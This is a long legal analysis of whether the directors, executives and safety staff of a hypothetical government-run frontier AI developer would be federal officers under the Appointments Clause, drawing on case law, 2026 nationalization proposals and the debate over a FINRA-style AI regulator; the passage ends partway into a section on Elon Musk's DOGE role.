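# Officer or Employee: The Constitutional Status of Directors and Executives at a Government-Run AI Developer

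## The Appointments Clause and the posts at a government-run AI developer

The Appointments Clause of the US Constitution (Article II, Section 2, Clause 2) sets out who may choose the officers of the federal government. It does not cover ordinary federal employees, whose hiring Congress and the agencies can arrange largely as they like. The Clause does not normally concern a private company that builds frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day). Shareholders elect the directors, the directors pick a chief executive, and the chief executive and other managers hire everybody else. If the federal government took over or set up such a company, some of those posts might become federal offices, and filling them in the usual corporate way might then be unconstitutional.

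No court has ruled on how the Appointments Clause applies to a government-run AI developer. The Clause's basic rules are settled, and courts have applied them to pension doctors, customs appraisers and patent judges. Extending those cases to the head of a model-training team requires analogy and, in places, guesswork.

### What the Clause says and what it is for

Under the Appointments Clause, as reproduced in the National Archives' *America's Founding Documents*, the President nominates and, "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", appoints ambassadors, Supreme Court judges and "all other Officers of the United States" whose offices are established by law. For "inferior Officers", Congress may instead pass a law that gives the power of appointment to "the President alone", to the courts or to "the Heads of Departments".

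That list is closed. A shareholders' meeting is not on it, and neither is a search committee.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, sets out the reasons the Supreme Court has given for this arrangement. Giving the President the choice stops Congress from filling executive posts with its own people. Requiring the Senate's consent stops the President from abusing the power and lets voters know whom to hold responsible for a bad appointment or the rejection of a good one. The exception exists because confirming every officer would have become "inconvenient" as the government grew, but Congress can give the power to appoint only to a few actors. Justice Clarence Thomas, concurring in *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), wrote that the short list keeps the lines of accountability clear, "giving the public someone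 to blame" for poor choices.

Congress creates the office, sets its pay and term, and can set reasonable qualifications, but it may not choose the person who fills it. The Congressional Research Service warns that a law that in effect directs the appointment of a particular individual risks exceeding Congress's power. This problem could arise early in a takeover if the statute nationalizing an AI developer named its current chief executive as head of the new entity to reassure staff. If that post were an office, the statute would be open to challenge for that reason alone.

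### Officers and employees

A person is an officer of the United States only if the post meets three conditions. It must be federal, so the head of a purely private company is not an officer, however powerful the company is. It must be continuing, with duties that pass to the next holder, rather than a one-off task. And it must carry "significant authority" under federal law, a threshold the Supreme Court set in Buckley v. Valeo (1976). The Court also describes the continuing position as one "established by law", and judges disagree about how specific that law must be. Anyone in the federal workforce whose post fails the test is an employee. Neither a job's title nor its place on an organization chart settles whether its holder is an officer.

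Officers are either principal or inferior. A principal officer must always be nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The clearest examples are department heads, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General, who report directly to the President. An inferior officer has a superior other than the President. In Edmond v. United States (1997), a case about military judges, the Supreme Court described inferior officers as people whose work is directed and supervised "at some level" by Senate-confirmed officers.

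Despite their name, inferior officers exercise significant authority, as principal officers do. Supervision, rather than the importance of the work, determines which class a post falls into. Inferior officers also need Senate confirmation unless Congress has passed a law letting the President alone, a court or a head of department appoint them. A head of department can be a cabinet secretary or the leadership of a freestanding part of the executive branch, including a board. The multi-member Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, counts as a head of department.

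The most useful recent case for an AI developer is about preventive medicine. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025), an employer and other challengers attacked the Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts that recommends health screenings and similar measures. They argued that its members were principal officers, whom the Secretary of Health and Human Services therefore could not appoint. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Court held that the members were inferior officers, for two reasons:

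- The Secretary could remove them at will.
- The Secretary could review their recommendations and block them before they took effect.

The Secretary's discretion to review the panel's decisions was enough, even though he could not order it to recommend something and would not review every decision. The Court did not say whether the power to remove members or the power to review decisions would be enough on its own. So there is no ruling yet on, for example, an AI safety panel whose members a cabinet secretary could dismiss but whose decisions nobody could reverse.

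Administrative patent judges were appointed as inferior officers, but no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. In United States v. Arthrex (2021), the Supreme Court held that this unreviewable power was incompatible with their appointment as inferior officers. The Court left the judges in place and struck out the rule that kept the head of the Patent and Trademark Office from reviewing their decisions.

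The Task Force also shows that a post can change from an employee's to an officer's without changing its name. When Congress put the panel into statute in 1999, the panel only gave advice, and the Court regarded its members at that stage as employees. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act required private health insurers to cover some of what the panel recommended. That gave its members significant authority, so they had to be appointed as officers. Members of an expert panel at an AI company could also become officers if a new law made the panel's advice binding on people outside the company.

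### Why the label matters

Most obviously, a post's constitutional status determines who does the hiring. If the head of model training is an employee, the company can recruit that person much as any technology company would, subject to any hiring rules Congress has set. If the post is an inferior office, the company's search committee could still find and interview candidates, but the President, a court or a head of department would have to make the final choice, and a statute would have to specify which. If it is a principal office, the Senate would have to confirm the appointee, and the delay would be a real disadvantage for a company whose models go out of date within months.

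An officer's actions can also be challenged in court if the appointment was invalid. The Supreme Court has been fairly generous to people who object in time. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a man convicted in the military justice system showed that two of the three judges on his appeal panel had no valid appointment, and the Court gave him a new hearing before a properly appointed panel. In *Lucia*, the Court did the same for an investment adviser facing $300,000 in penalties and a lifetime ban from the industry, because agency staff had picked his judge. But *Buckley* let a commission's past acts stand while taking away most of its powers for the future. The correct appointing official can also ratify a faulty appointment. Courts have generally accepted this for later decisions, but it does not necessarily resolve claims about earlier ones.

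It is hard to say what this would mean for an AI developer, because the new-hearing rule comes from cases about judges and a finished training run cannot be given a new hearing. A challenge looks more plausible where a decision harms an identifiable party, such as a supplier whose contract the company cancelled or an outside firm that a binding ruling kept from using a model. Even there the remedy is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that in several cases since *Lucia* the Supreme Court has not automatically ordered a new proceeding. It leaves open whether this is a trend, since two of the three cases it discusses were about protection from removal, not appointments.

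### How the question arose in 2026

This question became less hypothetical on February 24, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the President direct private industry in the name of national defense. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Act lets the President give government orders priority, and that it also contains broader, largely untested powers to make companies accept contracts and to allocate their services. He thought the legality of demanding Claude without its contractual restrictions was a close question, and that a demand to retrain the model would be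 harder to defend.

These powers govern what a company supplies and leave its directors and managers in place, so an order under the Act would probably not make any of them a federal officer. But such disputes could lead to nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, argued that a clash over who defines acceptable use is the kind of event that makes it plausible. It also described a temporary, government-directed restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised that decision among themselves. If Congress wanted a settled procedure, it would have to give someone the power to approve or refuse a release, and that person might well be an officer.

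On June 5 President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The administration was reportedly already in talks about a stake in OpenAI, but the details were not settled (Chen 2026, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*). By early July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity, according to Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

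Others wanted to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public stake of 50 percent, which Cameron (2026) criticized in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposed turning the two companies into democratically controlled national laboratories if they failed in the financial markets. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, though The Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

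None of these plans had been carried out by early December 2026, and the federal government runs no US frontier developer. In June, The Cairo Review described the country as "not close to formal nationalization". On October 30, Ackerman (2026) was still arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that the government should act. Two days later, Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that the President was considering federal stakes. The nearest precedent in the technology industry is the stake the administration has taken in the chipmaker Intel.

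### One company in three legal forms

The proposals differ so much that "a government-run AI company" could mean several things, and the Clause may treat them differently. To compare them, we can consider the same hypothetical company under different legal forms. The company is a frontier developer with its own data centers, a family of models, and customers inside and outside the government.

In one form, the company is a federally chartered corporation. Congress creates it by law, gives it a public purpose and specifies how its board is formed. If the federal government also controls the company, it is a government corporation. A national AI laboratory could take this form.

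In another, it is a seized company. The developer began as a private business, and the government has taken over its management, with or without buying the shares. The company may have a conservator, a person or agency with legal control of it in place of its directors and shareholders. An emergency takeover would probably look something like this.

In the mildest form, private investors still own all or most of the company and its ordinary management still runs it, but the government or another public body chooses one or more of the directors. A federal stake could come with such board seats, but it does not have to.

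In each form the company has the same ten posts.

| Post | What the holder does |
|---|---|
| Director | Votes on strategy, on the budget and on who should be chief executive |
| Chair | Leads the board and sets its agenda |
| Chief executive | Runs the company and approves its major commitments |
| Finance and procurement chief | Controls spending and signs contracts for chips, power and data centers |
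| Head of model training | Decides which models to train, on what data and with what built-in restrictions |
| Chief safety officer | Sets the safety tests and can hold up a training run or a launch |
| Release board member | Reviews whether a new model may go into use |
| Security chief | Guards the model weights and controls access to them |
| Evaluator | Tests models for dangerous abilities and reports the results |
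| Research engineer | Writes code and runs experiments under a manager's direction |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so the security chief has to protect the weights as well as the building. The release board has two versions. In one, it advises the chief executive, who is free to ignore it. In the other, its vote is binding, and the developer can't release a model it rejects. The two versions differ in much the same way as the Preventive Services Task Force before and after 2010.

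The duties in the table are the same under each legal form, but their source differs. A chief executive who turns away a customer may be acting under an act of Congress, a conservator's instructions or ordinary corporate bylaws. That source could determine whether the Appointments Clause applies, because the Clause covers only people who hold federal posts and exercise federal power.

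## When a company counts as part of the federal government

A post at an AI company can be a federal office only if the company is part of the federal government. Doing important work for the government is not enough, since defense contractors do that too and their staff are not federal officers. Congress also can't settle the question by labeling the company governmental or private. The main test comes from a Supreme Court case about a billboard.

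### The Amtrak case

Michael Lebron made billboard displays about public issues. In November 1992 he signed a contract to show one for two months in New York's Penn Station. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had the right to approve the text and artwork, and it rejected the display because it was political. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which restrains the government but not private businesses. He won in the district court, but the appeals court reversed, partly because the statute that created Amtrak declared that the railroad would not be a government agency.

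In the Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for eight of the nine justices, held that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes. He relied on three facts:

- **Congress created Amtrak by special law.** Amtrak was a District of Columbia business corporation on paper, but its own federal statute overrode the ordinary corporate rules on many points, including the choice of directors.
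- **Amtrak had governmental objectives.** Congress set it up to save passenger trains from extinction and gave it detailed public goals.
- **The government kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors.** The President appointed six of the nine, counting the Secretary of Transportation, who sat automatically. The Secretary picked two more by voting the government's preferred stock. Those eight chose the ninth, Amtrak's president.

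The word "permanent" matters because Scalia contrasted Amtrak with a private corporation whose stock the government holds only for a time. That description might fit a seized AI company, and perhaps the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under conservatorship. He also contrasted Amtrak with Comsat, a satellite company that Congress launched in 1962 with private money and only three presidential appointees on a board of fifteen.

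The Supreme Court accepted that the statute's disclaimer settled everything within Congress's control. Congress can exempt a corporation from statutes such as the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, and it can take away the corporation's immunity from lawsuits. But the disclaimer didn't decide the case, because Congress cannot determine whether the Constitution binds the corporation. Otherwise, Scalia wrote, a government could escape its most serious constitutional duties "by simply resorting to the corporate form". His example was a state that brought back racially segregated trains by running them through a state-owned Amtrak.

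Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented because Lebron had told both lower courts that Amtrak was not a government entity, and she thought the Court should have held him to that. She did not defend the disclaimer. Treating Amtrak as private, she saw the refusal as a business decision by a vice president whom the President had not appointed and whom the board had not told to refuse the display.

### From free speech to separation of powers

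*Lebron* was about individual rights, while an appointments dispute is about how the government organizes itself. The Court largely extended *Lebron* to disputes about government structure in 2015, in another case about Amtrak. A 2008 law had required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write joint performance standards for passenger trains. The railroads whose tracks Amtrak used had to put the standards into their contracts with it where practicable. They objected that Congress had given regulatory power to a private company, and the appeals court agreed, again relying on Amtrak's statutory label.

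The Supreme Court's *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* rejected that premise. For separation-of-powers purposes too, the "practical reality of federal control and supervision" outweighed the disclaimer. The Court looked at much more than the board:

- The Secretary of Transportation held all of Amtrak's preferred stock and most of its common stock.
- The President now appointed seven of the nine directors with the Senate's consent, and the executive branch thought he could dismiss them without cause.
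- Congress capped the directors' pay and required annual reports.
- Congress set goals that a profit-seeking railroad might not choose, such as reduced fares for disabled and elderly passengers. It even required a route between Louisiana and Florida.
- Amtrak had received more than $41 billion in federal subsidies over 43 years.

The Court did not say which of these facts were essential. That leaves some doubt about whether a company counts as part of the federal government if the government appoints its board but the company supports itself with its own revenue, as a successful AI developer might. The doubt is probably small, because *Lebron* did not depend on subsidies and its history of government corporations includes the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 and which sold goods and services commercially.

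Being part of the government helped Amtrak's defenders because the complaint about giving power to a private company no longer applied. But it also exposed Amtrak to new complaints. The railroads argued that having the other directors choose Amtrak's president raised an Appointments Clause problem. The Court sent that question back to the appeals court without answering it.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) connects *Lebron* to the Appointments Clause. The oversight board regulates the auditors of public companies, and its statute said that its members were not government officials. The Supreme Court still treated the board as part of the government and its members as officers of the United States. But both sides had agreed on those points, and the main dispute was over how hard it was to remove the members. In *The Test for Determining “Officer”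 Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on constitutional questions, took the decision as confirmation that *Lebron* governs appointments. That is a fair inference, but the decision is weaker authority because the Court did not have to argue for points that both sides accepted.

Two disputes in 2025 involved similar corporations. The first concerned the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, whose statute also disclaims agency status. In *Lebron*, the Supreme Court did not rule on the corporation's status, but noted that government appointees controlled its board, unlike Comsat's. In April 2025 President Trump moved to dismiss three of its directors. On June 8 a federal district judge in Washington declined to block the dismissals, because the corporation had not shown that it was likely to win.

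Congress founded the United States Institute of Peace, a nonprofit corporation, in 1984 to study and help resolve conflicts. On May 19, 2025, a district judge ruled that the institute exercised no executive power and that the President had to follow the statutory limits on removing its board members. An appeals panel suspended that ruling on June 27, reasoning that the institute's work abroad probably did involve executive power.

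Both cases were about firing directors, so they are only indirect evidence about appointing them. They do suggest that a nonprofit charter gives little protection to a corporation whose board the President appoints, and that lawyers for a national AI laboratory would do better to argue about the kind of power it has than about its charter. A laboratory that only published research could use the institute's argument, though that argument may carry little weight after the appeals panel's order. The argument would be much harder to make for a laboratory that decided which models the military could use.

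### What the Office of Legal Counsel changed

Until recently, it was unclear whether the executive branch regarded federal status as a requirement for being an officer. In 1996, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that the Clause does not apply to people outside federal employment. In 2007, it called that conclusion an "error" and described an office as a post to which the government has delegated some of its sovereign power. Taken literally, the 2007 view might make the chief executive of a fully private AI company an officer if Congress gave that person federal power. A 2019 OLC opinion treated the two positions as conflicting.

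In its opinion of January 16, 2025, the Office of Legal Counsel told the general counsels of the executive branch that the Clause reaches only a continuing position that is "part of the federal government for constitutional purposes". It argued that its earlier opinions mostly agree, because both looked to the practical test in *Lebron* and neither treated Congress's label as decisive. That reading is generous, since one of those opinions used the word "error". Still, under the 2025 opinion, government lawyers should establish that the AI company is part of the government before they consider how powerful its executives are.

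The same reasoning explains why some people who help carry out federal law don't need a federal appointment. State officials normally hold state offices even when a federal statute assigns them duties. Private citizens who sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act hold no government position.

OLC cautioned in a footnote that the exact wording of the *Lebron* test might not suit every situation, because *Lebron*, the 2015 Amtrak case and *Free Enterprise Fund* all concerned government corporations. OLC did not say when different wording would be needed or what it should be. A company that started out private and then came under government management is an obvious candidate. OLC's view also does not bind the courts, which could adopt a broader test.

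### Federal power and local power

Congress can create a public body whose members are not federal officers if they exercise the power of another government. In *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico v. Aurelius Investment* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the members of a board Congress set up to oversee Puerto Rico's finances had "primarily local powers and duties", so the Appointments Clause did not apply to them. The Office of Legal Counsel explains that the Constitution lets Congress set up local governments for the territories and the District of Columbia, and that the officers of those governments exercise local power.

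This exception would almost certainly not cover a company that trained frontier models for the whole country, wherever Congress put its data centers. Registering the company in Washington, DC, would not make its work local, just as incorporation there did not make Amtrak's work local. A small public company that ran models for Puerto Rico's own schools and hospitals might qualify.

### If the company is private

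If private shareholders choose most of the company's board and Congress did not create it, the company fails the *Lebron* test and its managers are not officers. But a separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, still limits how much federal power Congress can give to private parties like them.

The leading case is *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) reads it to mean that a private body can have significant and continuing responsibilities in a federal program as long as it is subordinate to a federal agency. In *Kerpen v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (2018), a federal appeals court rejected an Appointments Clause challenge because the body was not federal. The court applied the nondelegation doctrine instead, and OLC thinks that was correct.

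For an AI company, the difference is who makes the final decision. Congress could probably ask a private developer to test its competitors' models for dangerous abilities and recommend which ones to hold back, but an agency would have to be able to overrule those recommendations. If the developer could block a competitor's model without government review, the law would be at serious risk of being struck down, even though none of the developer's staff were officers.

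### The dispute over a private regulator for AI

This rule became important to AI policy in 2026 because of proposals to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit corporation that regulates securities brokers in the United States. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a merger of two private regulators. It investigates and punishes brokers and can expel them, and the SEC can change or veto its rules.

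An April proposal for a federally supervised body of this kind for frontier AI had gained powerful supporters by the summer, its author wrote in Lawfare. Google adopted the idea in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body to be running before the end of the year. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. The SEC would oversee the new body, as it does FINRA.

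The Washington Legal Foundation, a law firm and policy center that promotes free markets, thinks the plan is unconstitutional. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argued that there can't be a FINRA for AI because FINRA violates the Appointments Clause: it enforces federal law, but none of its staff were appointed in a way the Clause allows.

The full argument is in a friend-of-the-court brief that the foundation filed in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, a broker's challenge to a disciplinary order. There, Andrews and Morgan (2026), in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur*, made three main points:

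- FINRA is private in name only. Congress requires it to apply federal securities law, and the SEC can rewrite its rules.
- Its work is executive work. A judge on the same appeals court has called its hearing officers "near carbon copies" of the SEC judges whom the Supreme Court found to be officers in *Lucia*.
- Allowing the arrangement would invite evasion. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court rejected independent agencies that carry out the law outside the President's control. Congress could rebuild them as nonprofit corporations, for example by replacing the SEC with a "Securities and Exchange Corporation".

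The best reply is that FINRA does not meet the *Lebron* test and does not need to. It grew out of private bodies, and the government does not appoint its board. Under *Sunshine Anthracite*, a private body's role is lawful because an agency closely supervises it, so it would be odd if the same supervision also made the body part of the government. The plan for AI would include that supervision. In a description that Morgan quotes, Mark Thomas, a supporter, wanted a federal agency to be able to direct or veto the body's actions, with appeals going first to that agency and then to the federal courts.

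Supporters also defend the model on practical grounds. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued for it because frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. That may be a good reason to want such a body, but it doesn't resolve the constitutional objection.

Under current law, the reply looks stronger than the objection, but not by much. Most brokers practically have to join FINRA, and the Cato Institute (2026) describes how the government has gradually taken more control over such regulators' rules and decisions. If that continues, it will be harder to call them private. OLC's footnote also leaves room for a court to find that a body is governmental even if it doesn't match the *Lebron* formula.

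The courts have so far avoided the question. In 2022 FINRA disciplined the brokerage Alpine Securities and later tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. Alpine sued, and in 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had reviewed the decision. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the panel was unanimous on that point, and the majority did not rule on the merits of the Appointments Clause challenge.

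In June 2026 another appeals court ruled against a firm owner who said FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reported that the judges also raised doubts about deciding such cases without a jury, a constitutional problem separate from appointments. The court hearing *Kielczewski* could finally answer the appointments question. It had not scheduled oral argument when the foundation filed its brief on July 22, and it seems not to have ruled by early December.

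Judging by the Alpine order, a private body that could ban an AI model at once, with government review only afterwards, would be much more open to legal challenge than one whose bans took effect only after an agency had a chance to reverse them.

### Reading an AI company's charter

The easiest case is the hypothetical AI developer when it is federally chartered and the government owns all its shares. Whether it counts as part of the federal government depends mostly on its charter, and some clauses matter much more than others.

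| Clause in the charter | Effect on the company's constitutional status |
|---|---|
| Congress creates this particular company by statute | Meets the first part of the *Lebron* test |
| The company must serve national security and public research | Meets the part about governmental objectives |
| The President appoints most of the directors, with no end date | Meets the part about permanent control |
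| The company "is not an agency of the United States" | None, though it can exempt the company from some statutes |
| The company must operate for profit under ordinary business law | Little or none, since Amtrak's statute had similar terms |
| Customers, not taxpayers, fund the company | Removes one sign of federal control, but probably not a decisive one |
| The government must sell its shares by a fixed date | Weakens the claim that federal control is permanent |

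With the first three clauses in place, the company is almost certainly part of the federal government for constitutional purposes. The Supreme Court has not held this in a contested Appointments Clause case, but it is hard to see how the Court could distinguish such a company from Amtrak. All ten posts would then be federal, though not all of their holders would be officers.

Congress might try to limit the President's influence by making him choose directors from a list that universities and AI researchers draw up, but the company would probably still count as part of the government. Amtrak's statute limited the President's choices in much the same way, and the Supreme Court saw those limits as one branch of government restricting another, which left the government as a whole in control.

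A company whose charter didn't mention presidential appointments would be harder to classify. If a cabinet secretary voted all the shares, the government would still choose every director. After the United States bought the Panama Railroad in the early twentieth century, the Secretary of War elected its 13 directors under a charter that New York had granted in 1849. The *Lebron* opinion describes that railroad as a business in which the government appointed a majority of the board, so voting control probably counts. It would count for less if the government could sell the shares whenever it liked.

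A company's status is most doubtful when its board renews itself. Congress could let the President choose the first directors and let them pick their own successors, while the Treasury kept the shares but lost the right to vote them. The government would then own the company without having permanent authority to appoint its board. A court that applied the *Lebron* formula strictly might call the company private, but one that followed the 2015 decision would look at practical control and could well call it part of the government, particularly if Congress set its research goals and paid for its chips. If the company did count as private, the nondelegation rule would bar Congress from giving it binding power over other developers without an agency to supervise it.

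The charter should also cover subsidiaries, because an AI company might want to put model training or its data centers into separate companies. Government corporations once created subsidiaries freely. In the Second World War era, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation set up several, including the Defense Plant Corporation and the Metals Reserve Company, which created subsidiaries of its own. By 1945 there were 58 government corporations, and Congress passed a law that year forbidding new ones without its specific authorization. If the AI company's charter did authorize a training subsidiary, letting the parent's managers choose the subsidiary's board would probably not make it private. The government would still control it through the parent, and *Lebron* was meant to defeat devices like a second layer of incorporation.

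## What makes a position continuing and established by law

If an AI company is part of the federal government, all of its posts are federal, but many of the people who hold them may not be officers. An officer must also hold a "continuing" position "established by law". Courts have given "continuing" a fairly stable meaning over two centuries of cases. The meaning of "established by law" is much less certain, and it is one of the main issues in the lawsuits over Elon Musk's work for the Trump administration in 2025.

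### Duties that outlast the person

In *United States v. Maurice* (1823), the government sued to recover money from an Army "agent of fortifications". Chief Justice John Marshall, sitting as a circuit judge, had to decide whether the agent's post was an office. He reasoned that if a job's duties "continue, though the person be changed", it is very hard to distinguish the job from an office. The appointment was invalid because a cabinet member had made it without the Senate, but the government could still sue for its money. The Justice Department's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), a survey of the old cases by the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), cites the Illinois Supreme Court's view that Marshall would have found no office if the agent's job had been to oversee the building of a single fort.

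The Supreme Court gave a fuller definition in *United States v. Hartwell* (1867). The defendant, a clerk to the assistant treasurer in Boston, was charged under an embezzlement statute that covered public officers. The Court wrote that an office "embraces the ideas of tenure, duration, emolument, and duties" (an emolument is pay). The clerk's job met this definition because a department head had appointed him, the law fixed his pay, he would have kept his place if his boss had left, and his duties were "continuing and permanent, not occasional or temporary". Today he might well count as an employee for lack of significant authority, but the case is still a standard starting point on continuity.

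In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Court held unanimously that a doctor who examined pensioners was not an officer under a criminal statute, because he acted only when the Commissioner of Pensions called on him "in some special case". The Commissioner had appointed him and paid him for each examination. As the Congressional Research Service notes, it also mattered that he kept no public place of business, apparently took no oath and was not paid from a regular appropriation.

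*Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890) applied these ideas to the Appointments Clause. An importer who disputed a customs valuation could demand a new one, and the customs collector then chose a "discreet and experienced merchant" to carry it out with a general appraiser. If the two agreed, their decision was final. Importers who disliked the result argued that the merchant was an improperly appointed officer. The Court, again unanimous, held that he was not an officer because he was an expert "selected for the special case", with no general functions and no right to act in the next dispute.

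The merchant helped make a binding decision about how much tax other people owed, so the result means a person can exercise real federal power without being an officer, as long as the job is a one-off.

Early Presidents relied on the same idea in diplomacy. In 1805 Thomas Jefferson sent Senator Daniel Smith to negotiate treaties with the Cherokee without Senate confirmation. Smith kept his seat, although the Constitution bars members of Congress from holding federal office. A House committee later concluded that an assignment like this was not an office.

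### Temporary posts that were still offices

A post can have an end date and still be an office. The hard part is telling a temporary office from an odd job.

In *United States v. Eaton* (1898), the Supreme Court held that a vice consul who stood in for a consul "for a limited time and under special and temporary conditions" remained an inferior officer. OLC reads *Eaton* as a case about whether a stand-in truly holds an existing office, not whether an office exists at all. If that's right, *Eaton* is more relevant to an interim chief executive at an AI company than to a post that Congress creates for a year.

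*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) is better evidence. A special court had appointed an independent counsel to investigate a particular matter, and her office would end when the work did. The Supreme Court still thought it "clear" that she was an officer, though no party disputed this. The parties disagreed about whether she was a principal or an inferior officer, and the Court counted her limited tenure in favor of inferior. OLC explained in 2007 that she was an officer because the job was likely to last for years, came with a staff, and effectively displaced the Attorney General within its area.

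In *United States v. Donziger* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York reached the same conclusion about special prosecutors whom a trial court had appointed. Their duties would end once they had performed them, but the court held that the positions were not "transient or fleeting". To get there it used three factors, which the Justice Department had drawn from the older cases in 2007:

- **The post is not personal.** Its duties would pass to someone else if the holder left.
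- **The post is not transient.** The longer it lasts, or is likely to last, the more it looks like an office.
- **The duties are more than incidental** to the regular operations of government.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) admitted that the last two factors "escape precise definition". In 2025 it reexamined the third and noted that nineteenth-century cases seem to have used "incidental" to mean temporary, while the 2007 opinion used it to describe the nature of the work. OLC kept the factor, but for a new temporary post it now asks whether an officer has traditionally performed the same set of duties, and whether a single position would continue to perform them largely without interruption. This is meant to stop Congress from, for example, letting the post of Attorney General expire every year and then renewing it.

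The historical question will often help little with an AI company, since no federal officer has ever had the job of training frontier models. It would matter if the company took over an existing official's work. Suppose Congress moved a cabinet secretary's power to license exports of advanced chips to a two-year post at the company. That post would probably be continuing, because an officer did the work before and would presumably do it again afterwards.

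OLC calls these factors "only guideposts". Courts have sometimes treated temporary posts as offices. Several in the nineteenth century held that receivers of failed national banks were officers under a federal statute, and those decisions may bear on whether emergency managers installed by a seizure order are officers too.

### Whether a statute must name the post

Most agency posts are clearly "established by law". In *Lucia*, for example, a statute set out the judges' duties, salary and means of appointment. The question would be harder at a government-run AI company. Its charter might provide for the directors and perhaps the chief executive, but Congress is unlikely to write a section about the head of model training.

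Lower courts disagree about how specific a statute must be for a position to count as established by law. According to the Congressional Research Service, several have accepted positions that an agency created by regulation, where a statute let the agency's head appoint "officers or employees" or issue the regulations needed to carry out certain functions. Other decisions suggest that the statute must specifically name or describe the position.

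The law is even less clear when no statute supports the post. One view treats "established by law" as a requirement, so without a law there is no office, and therefore no officer to whom the Appointments Clause could apply. *Lucia* gives this view some support, because the Supreme Court wrote as if nobody could be an officer without a continuing post set up by law. But the judges in that case plainly held such posts, so the Court did not need to consider someone who did not.

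This view rewards evasion. In *Tucker v. Commissioner* (2012), a case about the IRS's internal appeals office, the federal appeals court in Washington thought it would be "anomalous" if the Clause did not cover existing posts with significant authority merely because nobody had formally created them. It said that the "established by law" question "may but need not be" the starting point, and decided the case without answering it.

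OLC similarly reasoned in 2007 that Congress could not avoid the Clause by authorizing a contract for someone to supervise the Justice Department and arguing that no law had created an "office" of Attorney General. The test is whether the law, whatever its form, gives the position continuing federal power. OLC added that the position must have some legal authority of its own. Assisting someone who has authority isn't enough, and neither is having duties that exist only at a superior's whim. A research engineer who runs whatever experiments a manager asks for would therefore not qualify.

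Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Trump v. United States* (2024), the case about presidential immunity from prosecution, that the President "cannot create offices at his pleasure", because the Constitution gives that power to Congress. The colonists had complained in the Declaration of Independence that the King had "erected a multitude of New Offices". On this view, a person whose position has no statute behind it has no right to exercise its power, and the missing statute does not free that person from constitutional limits.

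This seems the most convincing answer, though only one justice signed that opinion. It gives effect to the words "established by law" without turning them into a loophole. A challenger would then have to argue that there was no office to fill, rather than that the wrong person made the appointment.

Another view, held by Thomas, would make this half of the test much more important. In his *Lucia* concurrence, he suggested that the Founders probably regarded every federal civil official with "an ongoing, statutory duty" as an officer, however minor the duty. Schiff and Dunford (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Inferior and Non-Inferior Officers Under the Appointments Clause*, find the historical evidence for this fairly clear. This view is not current law, but if the Court adopted it, a charter that required the company's evaluators to test every model could make each of them an officer.

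### The litigation over Elon Musk's role

On January 20, 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order. He renamed an existing White House technology office and set up a temporary organization inside it, due to end on July 4, 2026. The order relied on a statute for the temporary organization but cited none for DOGE as a whole. Elon Musk was formally classified as a "special Government employee", a category for people who do temporary work for no more than 130 days in a year. The administration has maintained that he was an adviser to the President and not DOGE's formal administrator.

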